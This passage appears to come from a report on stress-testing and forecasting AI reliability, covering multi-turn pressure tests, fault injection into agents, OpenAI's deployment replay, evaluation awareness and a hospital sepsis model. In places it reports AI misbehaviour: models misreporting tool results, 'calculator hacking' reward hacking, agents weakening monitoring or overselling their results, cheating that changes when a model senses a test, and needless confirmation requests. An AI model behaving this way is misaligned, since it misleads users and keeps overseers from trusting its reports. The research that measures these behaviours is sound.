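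The most important circumstance was an abrupt change in meaning from one user message to the next. The researchers called this drift and measured it with a language-processing program. For GPT-4o, drift multiplied the estimated hazard by about 4.7 and cut the estimated time to failure to about 15% of what it would otherwise have been. But the follow-up messages came from eight types of template, so the amount of drift depended partly on which type came next. Some of the apparent effect of drift may therefore be due to the more persuasive templates.

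The accelerated failure time models predicted survival with about half the error of the Cox models (0.18 against 0.34). Part of this advantage may come from how the models were scored. One accelerated failure time model has a reported error of 0.000 at turn eight, which would require near-perfect predictions of which conversations would survive.

Li and colleagues also concluded that drift accumulated gradually over a conversation protects the model, lengthening the time to failure by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6. This is doubtful because accumulated drift is a running total that tends to be larger in longer conversations, so surviving longer may cause the higher drift. The paper also describes its high-risk group, which typically failed after about four turns, as the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated drift, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

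The models may still be useful as a warning system. In 140 conversations set aside for testing, a monitor based on one of them raised an alarm before the first wrong answer in 76% of the 88 that failed, typically two turns ahead. It raised a false alarm in 19% of the 52 that did not fail. A simpler alarm based on drift alone caught 62% of the failures and wrongly flagged 32% of the other conversations.

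These results don't carry over to ordinary conversations. Every conversation in the study put the model under pressure, so the acceleration factor of nearly 7 compares one kind of pressure with another, not pressure with normal use. Models may also fail in ordinary conversations for other reasons. Li and colleagues cite Laban and others (2025), who found that models do worse over many turns than in a single turn, and attributed this to models reaching conclusions too early and then relying on their own mistakes. This can happen even with a polite user. A wrong answer at turn six looks the same whether or not pressure caused it, but a model trained to resist pressure could still make errors that have other causes.

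Eight turns is also short compared with the conversations in which OpenAI saw ChatGPT's safeguards weaken. Suppose 15% of conversations fail within eight turns. If the risk of failure at each turn, for conversations that haven't yet failed, stays constant, about 87% will fail within 100 turns. If that risk falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of turns, only about 50% will. Data from eight turns might favour one of these patterns over the other, but couldn't show that it continues for the next 92 turns.

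### Changing the inputs

Lian, Freeman and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the Robustness of Artificial Intelligent Algorithms with Mixture Experiments*, stress-tested classifiers by changing the proportions of the classes in the training data. The classifiers had to sort pairs of genes into three classes. The researchers used a design from industries that blend ingredients, where the proportions must add up to one. One class made up 98% of the examples in some training sets, two classes made up 49.5% each in others, and in the rest all three were equal. The researchers combined these seven mixtures with two data sets and two algorithms, a neural network and XGBoost, which adds together many small decision trees. They ran each of the 28 combinations three times.

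They then tested the classifiers on data with the same class proportions as the training set, with equal proportions, and with the training proportions reversed. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a classifier scores a random member of a class higher for that class than a random non-member. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Training on equal proportions generally gave the best results, and XGBoost's average AUC was 0.11 to 0.14 higher than the neural network's.

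Lian and colleagues fitted a formula to the results that shows how much the test data matter. For the neural network on one of the data sets, trained on 98% class three, it gives these values:

| Mixture in the test data | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Same as in training | 1.00 |
| Equal thirds | 0.86 |
| Reversed (1% class three) | 0.74 |

A tester whose data had the same imbalance as the training data would have thought the classifier nearly perfect. (The formula is an approximation, and in some cases gives values slightly above 1, which is impossible.)

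A changed mix of classes is one of the few kinds of stress whose results testers can convert to normal use fairly easily. If they know the share of each class in use, and the error rate within each class doesn't change, they can weight the error rates by those shares to estimate the overall error rate. They need to record errors for each class to do this. They can't weight the AUC in the same way because it compares members of different classes.

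Results from corrupted inputs are harder to convert to normal operating conditions. Pan and colleagues describe an experiment by Faddi and others (2025), who trained an image classifier, altered its images with two standard attacks at chosen strengths, and counted its mistakes as they retrained it. Accuracy could fall under attack and recover with retraining. Pan and colleagues treat this as a laboratory version of accelerated life testing, with the strength of the attack in place of temperature. The comparison is only partly right, because the attacks use pixel changes calculated to mislead the classifier most, whereas rain on a camera lens changes the image without targeting the classifier's weaknesses. A classifier might therefore resist strong attacks but fail in light rain, or work well in a storm despite failing under weak attacks.

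### Breaking what surrounds an agent

Software engineers have long tested systems by deliberately breaking parts of the environment they run in, a practice called chaos engineering. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces it to Netflix's Simian Army, a set of programs that included Chaos Monkey. Chaos Monkey shut down servers at random to check that the system would start new ones, according to *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018). *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that engineers inject faults because many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for.

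Tan and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to agents with a program called AgentChaos, which intercepts the replies an agent receives from its language model. It can replace a reply with a server error, a timeout or an empty message, cut it to 30% of its length, garble its characters, or put it in the wrong format. It can do this once, on the first three calls, on a random 30% of calls, or on every call. These options, along with some combinations of faults, make 65 different tests.

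AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* gives results for five agent systems, four of which wrote short programs for the HumanEval benchmark. The table shows how many percentage points the share of tasks solved at the first attempt fell, averaged over the faults.

| Model | MapCoder | MAD | AutoGen | EvoMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6 | 24.2 | 19.4 | 18.5 |
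| GPT-5.2 | 49.3 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.5 | 17.7 | 15.4 | 19.9 |
| Seed-1.8 | 46.8 | 19.1 | 20.0 | 20.6 |

The ranking changes with the model, although the project's developers conclude that it is the same for every model and that an agent's architecture therefore determines how robust it is. In their figures, EvoMAC lost the least with Claude but the second most with each of the other models. Only MapCoder's position is constant. It passes its work through a fixed series of stages, so an early mistake carries into later stages. AgentChaos reports that a single early fault could reduce the success of such a system by up to 84%.

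The most obvious faults were not the most harmful. Agents usually noticed a server error and tried again. Replies cut off partway did the most damage. They could look like finished work, and automatic diagnosis correctly identified this fault only 4.3% of the time. *AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar pattern when it altered what tools returned to five agent configurations. For eight of its twelve kinds of fault, the agents passed between 78% and 100% of the tests on average. For the other four, mostly faults that made the returned data wrong without stopping the tool, they passed between 42% and 52%. Each configuration faced each fault only ten times, but the gap is too large to be chance.

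Experiments that seem to measure the same thing can produce opposite results. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tool calls failed at random 20% of the time, and most models did almost as well as without faults. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), average scores fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The experiments used different models, but they also used different faults, and many of those in the second were permanent. If each call fails independently 20% of the time, an agent that tries three times will fail only 0.8% of the time. Retrying a permanently broken tool doesn't help, so the agent needs another way to do the task.

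The second experiment also compared two open models from OpenAI, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The larger one showed no sign of keeping a greater share of its normal score. The programs that connected the models to their tools made more difference. This result is a reason not to assume that a larger model will cope better, but two models from one family are too few to show that size never helps.

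An AI system that passes one stress test may still fail a similar one. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes how Phi-4-mini, a small model, learned to repair its answers when a tool silently returned bad data in one particular way. It then made no mistakes with that fault but answered wrongly 45% of the time with five similar ones. When it was trained to refuse instead, it answered wrongly 7% of the time on the unfamiliar faults. When the tool gave a false answer and supported it in every query, both versions were wrong every time.

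Faults can also spread from one part of a system to another. Pan and colleagues describe a simulation in which another team injected errors into the parts of a self-driving car's software that detect objects and locate the car. The team modelled each part's error rate as the sum of its own errors and those triggered by the other parts. This model fitted the results better than models that treated the parts as independent. Testing each part alone and adding up the failure rates would therefore give the wrong total for the car.

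### Why the results rarely give a failure rate

The previous section's checklist requires that a stress test produce the same failures as ordinary use, and that a theory or long experience support the conversion from test results to ordinary use. Few AI stress tests meet either condition. AI has no accepted counterpart to the Arrhenius relation. Nobody can say how many ordinary conversations are equivalent to one hostile one, and doubling the strength of an attack on an image doesn't correspond to any fixed number of months of driving.

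Even when the stress has a natural unit, a simple conversion to normal conditions can be badly wrong. Suppose an agent makes ten calls to its model per task, and one reply in 1,000 is cut short in normal use. A tester cuts short 30% of replies, 300 times the normal rate, and divides the resulting failure rate by 300 to estimate the rate in normal use. The correct conversion depends on whether the agent fails after any shortened reply or can recover from one but not from two.

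| | Fails after one | Fails after two |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in the test | 97% | 85% |
| Test rate divided by 300 | 0.32% | 0.28% |
| True rate in normal use | 1.0% | 0.0045% |

The tester would estimate nearly the same failure rate for both agents, but the estimate would be three times too low for the first and over 60 times too high for the second. To choose the right formula, the tester would need to know how each agent fails, just as engineers need a separate acceleration factor for each failure mechanism. Testing at 1% and 5% as well as 30% would help reveal the difference.

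Stress can also create failures whose causes are rare or absent in use. Li and colleagues' hostile follow-ups are one example, and forecasts from adversarially chosen prompts have also done poorly, as the next section describes. Missing failures that do occur in use is at least as serious an error. A test that speeds up sessions removes idle time, and a test that breaks tools one at a time may never break all of them at once, as a regional power cut could.

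A more promising approach is to keep the stress separate from its frequency. Hong and colleagues propose calculating the overall failure rate as

λ = λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + …,

where λ₁ is how often the first kind of disturbance occurs in use and p₁ is the chance that it causes a failure, and so on for the other kinds. Stress tests can estimate the chances, and field records can supply the frequencies. Suppose a service gets 1,000 shortened replies and 20,000 server errors a day. If tests show that a shortened reply ruins half of the tasks it affects and a server error ruins 1%, the developer can expect 500 + 200 = 700 failed tasks a day. Fixing the rarer disturbance would prevent more failures.

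IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos*, a copy of the project's code, checks after each task whether the fault occurred and excludes the tasks where it didn't. The result is the chance of failure given the fault, which the formula requires. But the headline figures average over faults that happen once and faults that happen on every call, so a developer would need the separate results for each type.

The formula works only if disturbances arrive one at a time, injected faults resemble real ones, and the list of disturbances is complete. During an outage, errors come in bursts rather than one at a time. Pan and colleagues doubt that injected faults resemble real ones, and argue that researchers need to check the faults they construct against field observations before using them to estimate failure rates. The list omits any disturbance that nobody has thought of, as probably happened with the idle-session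 bug.

Engineers can sometimes check directly whether simulated results hold in the real world. Hong and colleagues cite a study of self-driving cars by Fremont and others, which repeated simulated tests on a real track. Of the tests that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and of those that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were safe on the track. Even with these percentages, simulation can miss many unsafe cases, because most simulated tests of a good car will be safe. If 100 out of 1,000 tests were unsafe in simulation and the percentages held, about 123 would be unsafe on the track, and nearly half of those would have been safe in simulation. Repeating the tests on a track reveals this error, but few such comparisons exist for AI agents.

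### Finding faults and checking recovery

A stress test can be worth running even if it doesn't predict a failure rate, because it can expose weaknesses, as highly accelerated life testing (HALT) does in hardware. A developer who learns that an agent treats a partial reply as complete can make the agent check for a proper ending, without knowing how often replies get cut short. As with HALT, the fix is worthwhile only if the failure could happen in use. This one could, because networks sometimes drop connections, and checking a reply takes little effort.

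Stress tests are also a good way to check how a system recovers from a fault, however rare the fault is. If a backup doesn't start when an engineer disconnects the main system, it is unlikely to start in a real outage. Waymo could have simulated a blackout across its whole fleet and seen requests for help accumulate, without estimating the chance of a substation fire. *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, recommends injecting faults into agent systems at least once a month. Developers should decide before each test which backup should start, how much loss of performance is acceptable, and how quickly the system should recover.

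Chaos engineers often test the live system rather than a copy. The live system already has the real traffic, hardware and settings, including any that the engineers didn't know mattered. But a failed test can harm real users, so engineers need a copy to test how an agent that can send money or delete files handles the more dangerous faults. A copy lacks some of the live system's conditions, but engineers can add many of them, including idle time.

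## Replaying real use before release

A stress test can measure how often a condition causes a failure, but not how often the condition occurs in real use. A developer that has already released a model can estimate this from stored conversations with that model, which contain the conditions of use in roughly their real proportions. In deployment simulation, the developer replays the openings of those conversations with an unreleased model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested the method on OpenAI's models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

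### How a replay works

The method has five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and deletes the rest.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply to each opening, in an environment as close as possible to the real service.
3. An automated auditor searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
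4. The developer fixes the instructions for grading each kind of failure, and a grader model labels every reply. The share of replies with a given failure is the forecast for the release.
5. After the release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

Suppose the candidate replies to 200,000 openings and the grader finds 30 replies that misreport what a tool returned. The forecast is then 15 per 100,000 replies. If the same grader later finds 20 per 100,000 in real use, the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.3.

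The developer samples messages rather than whole conversations, so a conversation with 50 user messages has 50 chances of selection. The test therefore includes long conversations, in which OpenAI had found that ChatGPT's safeguards weaken, without anyone having to select them deliberately. But the old model wrote all the earlier replies, so the candidate's own mistakes can't build up from one turn to the next. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

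The check after release uses the same graders as the forecast. If they can't recognise a failure, it will be missing from both the forecast and the rate measured after release, and the forecast will look accurate. For dishonest behaviour, the graders also read the model's written reasoning, so they depend on its intentions appearing there.

### Forecasts for three releases

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four successive releases of OpenAI's reasoning models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of failure for the last three releases. These included forbidden content, such as help with violent crime, and dishonest behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results. All the conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out enterprise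 accounts, programming agents, software that calls the models directly, and any conversation with an attached file. The forecasts therefore cover only part of ChatGPT's operational profile.

OpenAI already compared models before release using a set of challenging prompts, which were real prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. The researchers tested whether the replay or the challenging prompts better predicted if a failure would become more or less common. In the nine categories where they could compare the two methods, 13 failure rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one release to the next. The replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the challenging prompts seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, the replay correctly predicted the direction of about 84% of changes that large.

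The gap between 92% and 54% depends partly on how the researchers counted ties. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties on extremist content. The prompts never elicited such content from any of the models, so they predicted no change. Without those three cases, the gap narrows to nine out of ten versus seven out of ten. Counting the ties as misses is still reasonable, since a test that always returns zero gives no warning of an increase.

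As with an accelerated life test, the developer needs a formula to convert results on the challenging prompts to normal use. The researchers fitted one for each category,

log q = α · log x + β,

where x is the failure rate on the challenging prompts and q is the rate in real use. Each line rested on only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 gave forbidden help with non-violent crime on 0.0% of its challenging prompts, and the formula turned this into a forecast of 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 11.4. The replay, which needed no conversion, had forecast 12.0.

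Over all three releases, the replay's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Failure rates often change little between releases, so a developer could also do well by assuming that the new model will fail as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues compared the two methods for GPT-5.4, scoring each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of failures. The replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66).

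The replay was more likely to improve on the old rate in categories where the rate changed more. Its forecast was closer to the actual rate than the old rate was in eight of the 11 categories that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and in three of the other nine. This difference is partly built in, because the old rate is by definition off by at least a factor of 1.5 in the first group and by less in the second. A developer also can't know before release which group a category will fall into.

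Before release, a developer knows how far the forecast differs from the old rate. For GPT-5.4, the two differed by a factor of about two or more in six categories. The table gives the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
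| Reasoning that it is in an evaluation | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Four of the six rates moved in the forecast direction. The replay forecast the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly, and that is the kind of change a developer most needs to know about before a release. The replay also forecast large falls in fabricated facts and calculator hacking, but both became more common.

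The researchers publicly registered only the first set of forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out, on 6 March 2026. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The March forecasts were not significantly better than either the old rates (p = 0.64) or the challenging prompts (p = 0.13). The April forecasts did beat the challenging prompts (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the researchers corrected an error that had made the challenging prompts' forecasts look worse than they were. The replay still did better, but by a smaller margin (p = 0.047), and the researchers don't count this result as confirmation because they made the correction so late.

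### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser tool to do arithmetic but acted as if it had searched the web. For example, if a user asked how much a 3% rise would add to a salary, the model might type the sum into the browser and present the result as something it had found online. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high score in training without doing what the score was meant to reward. The arithmetic may be correct, but the model misleads the user about where the answer came from.

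Replay has a mixed record on calculator hacking. When the researchers replayed GPT-5's conversations with GPT-5.1, the automated auditor flagged the behaviour as new, so OpenAI could have known about it before the release. This was the only significant new misbehaviour they knew of in the period, so the auditor's ability to find new kinds has been tested only once, and on a fairly common behaviour that was easier to find. For GPT-5.4, when the behaviour was already known, the forecast of its rate was 21 times too low. Assuming the same rate as GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

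To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Let F be the original forecast, made from GPT-5.2's conversations, R the rate in this second replay, and P the real rate. Then

P/F = (P/R) × (R/F).

P and R use the same model and mix of conversations, so P/R measures the error from the replay environment. R and F use the same model and environment, so R/F measures the effect of the change in conversations. The two errors can partly cancel if one pushes the forecast up and the other pushes it down.

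For calculator hacking, P/F was about 21. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect this was mainly because they generated the replies with different software from what serves real users, a mismatch they have since corrected. Calculator hacking involves a browser, so it makes sense that it would be sensitive to the difference in software.

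The conversations mattered less, though the models were successive members of one family with similar uses. For the typical category, the rate varied more within a release than between releases. OpenAI also updated its system prompts during each release, which may explain some of that variation. The researchers drew openings from the whole period of the previous release, and now think that using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

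### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on files, websites and databases that have changed since. Giving the candidate access to the live systems would solve this, but the candidate could then leak data or delete files during the test.

Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had worked with Codex, the company's programming agent, running on GPT-5.4. When the candidate, GPT-5.5, called a tool, the simulator made up a plausible result. It had four aids:

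- the original session, so that an identical call could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services.

The simulator could also use the original session to reproduce failures such as a dropped connection. The researchers note that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. A simulator whose tools always worked would therefore make the candidate look better behaved than it is.

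OpenAI tested realism by showing another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asking which was real. This judge mistook the simulation for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, which is close to chance. A better judge might still tell them apart, and simulated continuations can look real but have a different failure rate. As a more direct test, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself and got failure rates close to the real ones, which it describes as "just about, within error bars". It also used replay to forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the study doesn't compare that forecast with GPT-5.5's later behaviour.

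The researchers used only sessions for which they had the complete code, and most outside companies' agents work with systems that are harder to copy than a code repository.

### Using public conversations

Outside auditors can't replay private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used the public dataset WildChat instead. It contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, when volunteers got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for sharing their chats. The researchers had five recent OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in real use.

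Forecasts from WildChat were less accurate but still informative. For the three models in the main study, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would fail more often 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Replaying WildChat reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use, although the conversations predate the behaviour by more than a year. An auditor can therefore use old conversations to find some faults in a new model, because the faults come from the model and the conversations only need to give them an opportunity to appear.

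WildChat contains few long or complicated tasks in which failures could appear. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. For the six kinds of failure most closely connected with agents, such as misrepresenting finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Reporting only the average over all kinds of failure would hide this difference.

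Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for dishonest behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, which a grader can't identify without evidence that the model was uncertain.

Newer public collections might supply better openings for agents. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) covers 8,600 real programming sessions, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce, the research organisation where Zhang works. In the SWE-chat sessions, agents seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission 1.9% of the time and seriously oversold their results 1.8% of the time. In Transluce's sessions, the figures were 0.0% and 0.1%. The mix of models may explain some of the difference, but an auditor who replayed only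 one of these collections could easily misjudge the rate in the other.

### Whether the model notices

Ordinary safety tests are often recognizable as tests. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave finished transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was an evaluation or real use. They searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They also looked for metagaming, meaning any reasoning about how others oversee or grade the model.

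| Measure | Ordinary tests | Replay | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts classified as evaluations | 98.9–100% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Model states that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | at most 0.05% | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76% | at most 0.3% | 0.12% |

The figures for stated awareness in ordinary tests come only from alignment tests. The upper limits for the replay are based on the researchers' statement that its rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Cues such as exam-style questions, or a request for a file named "solution.py", often revealed that a conversation was a test. Some of the real conversations classified as evaluations came from users who were trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

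The replay thus removed most signs of a test. But in this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. Before release, a candidate model continues conversations that another model began, and a capable candidate might detect that the earlier replies don't sound like its own.

High awareness of being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. The usual fear is that a model behaves well because it knows it is in a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a supporting experiment in which a model's covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed its reasoning about being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports similar evidence from a small test in an environment that tempted models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of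 a benchmark cut cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but cut cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The test took a couple of days and used a single environment, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is too large to dismiss.

Developers don't always measure how a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and judged that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company said little about how the choices changed, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell whether to adjust the measured failure rates up or down.

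### When models do worse in tests

Evaluation awareness can also make a model look less safe than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how OpenAI's agents behaved in safety tests and in real use. In the tests, an agent working on a long task comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide what to do. The researchers matched these test decisions with decisions in real use that depended on a similar distinction. All six models succeeded less often in the tests than in real use, and for some the gap was large.

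Telling the agents only that they were in an evaluation didn't significantly change their success rates, so knowing about the test did not explain the gap. When the researchers also stated the evaluation's purpose, success rates changed a great deal, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. The models with the largest gaps also named a wrong purpose most often in their reasoning.

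A plausible explanation is that an agent tries to do well at whatever it infers the test measures. For example, an agent repairing a program might find a notice that forbids changing a certain file. It will stop and ask if it infers that the test is about respecting restrictions, but if it infers that the test is about programming skill, it may treat the notice as part of the problem and work around it. At a real company, where there is no test, it may simply obey the notice.

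The experiment with stated purposes is good evidence that a model's beliefs about a test can change its behaviour. The size of the gap between tests and real use is less certain, because the measured gap depends on how well the researchers matched the two sets of decisions. If the real warnings were clearer or the tasks easier, agents would do better in real use for that reason alone.

Peralice's result doesn't contradict this one, since the models and tasks were different. Together, the two results mean that a developer can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that models always behave worse in real use than in tests. The developer has to compare behavior in both settings, for each model and kind of test, to find out where it is worse. OpenAI has begun to track the difference for this purpose.

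### Simulating the customers as well

A replay stops after the agent's first new reply, because the customer in a recorded conversation can't respond to it. The digital bank Nubank avoids this by simulating its customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of the bank's card-support agents in which a language model plays a customer with a particular goal and writing style, and responds to what the agent says. The simulator also intercepts the agent's tool calls and supplies made-up results. A conversation ends when the customer reaches the goal or can't reach it, or when the conversation hits a length limit.

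Nubank had already used four versions of its card-delivery agent with real customers, so the researchers compared 250 simulated conversations per version with 1,000 real ones. They graded both sets for the same five kinds of failure. The simulation identified the best and worst versions but swapped the two in between. The correlation between simulated and real failure scores was 0.74. With only four versions, unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time. A simpler simulator, made of two language models with written instructions, ranked the best version last.

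The simulated customers also wrote far more than real ones. In 89% of real conversations, the customer wrote no more than 50 words in total, compared with 22% of simulated ones. Only 0.1% of real customers wrote 200 words or more, but 15% of simulated ones did. An agent that misunderstands short, vague messages would therefore do better in the simulation than at the bank.

Nubank uses the simulation to decide which changes are worth trying with real customers. For this, the simulation has to rank versions and catch serious faults, but it doesn't have to give exact failure rates. It caught failed tool calls and a server set up without the software to interpret tool calls. The team also used it to compare 29 configurations in over 16,000 conversations without exposing customers to any of them. In a later live trial, the model chosen this way raised the share of sessions resolved without a request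 for human help by 8.82 percentage points. The trial shows that the chosen model was better than the old one, but not that it was the best of the 29, since the bank didn't try the others on customers.

Alcobaça and colleagues deliberately stop the simulation at the tool boundary, the point where the agent hands a request to the bank's systems. They test whether the agent requests the right action, but not what happens afterward, so they miss delays, lasting changes to records, and side effects. Suppose an agent orders a replacement card, gets no answer for 30 seconds, and orders another, so the customer receives two. The simulation would miss this failure because it confirms the first order at once. The team also needed the live servers to learn that the new model's slowest responses were 25% faster than the old one's.

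### Failures outside the replay

A replay can find only failures that its openings trigger and that occur often enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the practical limit in its experiments at about one failure in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of a million would have only about a 10% chance of containing an example. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards, and cite the work on forecasting from extreme values.

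Unknown kinds of failure have to be more common than known kinds before anyone will find them. The researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They took this as evidence that none occurred more often than about once in 35,000 conversations. A failure at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample, and they assumed that the auditor would notice anything that appeared at least ten times. If the auditor can miss a subtle failure that appears ten or more times, the one-in-35,000 limit doesn't hold.

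Replaying more conversations doesn't help if none of them includes the condition that triggers the failure. For example, when a company launches a new tool, no earlier conversation includes it. Liu gives the general argument in *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions*. If an unsafe model behaves identically to a safe one in every situation a test contains, no amount of testing in those situations can distinguish them. A claim that a model is safe elsewhere therefore needs a further assumption linking its behavior in the tested situations to its behavior in others.

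In July 2026, OpenAI described a model that could work on its own for much longer than earlier ones. During internal use, it misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused that use. Conversations with earlier models would have been a poor guide to this behavior, because those models had not worked for so long without supervision. OpenAI then built new tests from the incidents and found that versions of the model that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in use.

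Replay also tends to leave out the servers and software around the model. A replay that starts from a stored, complete history would not have exposed Anthropic's idle-session bug, and a replay on separate machines would have bypassed the servers involved in the company's misrouted requests and corrupted output. To catch such faults, a developer would have to send the old conversations through the same servers and software that customers use, with the original pauses and traffic volume.

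## The same system compared across sites

Researchers can measure one model at several hospitals or on several companies' servers, whereas a replay puts a new model into old conditions. If the results differ, the cause lies in the sites or in how people measured the model there, and these are hard to tell apart.

### A sepsis alarm in American hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose records software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on their own hospital's records. The sample was 27,697 patients over ten months, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

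University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives an AUC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis model, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It detected a third of sepsis cases, according to the review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*.

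Singh traced the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply differently, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Testing a model that way gives it credit for flagging sepsis that a clinician has already recognized. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. The fall to 0.63 therefore reflects both a different hospital and a different evaluation method, and Singh himself said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* recounts other outside tests of the model, which produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

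Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. It uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can fit it to its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 health organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) measured the new version in live use at four health systems, over 227,091 hospital and emergency visits.

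| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

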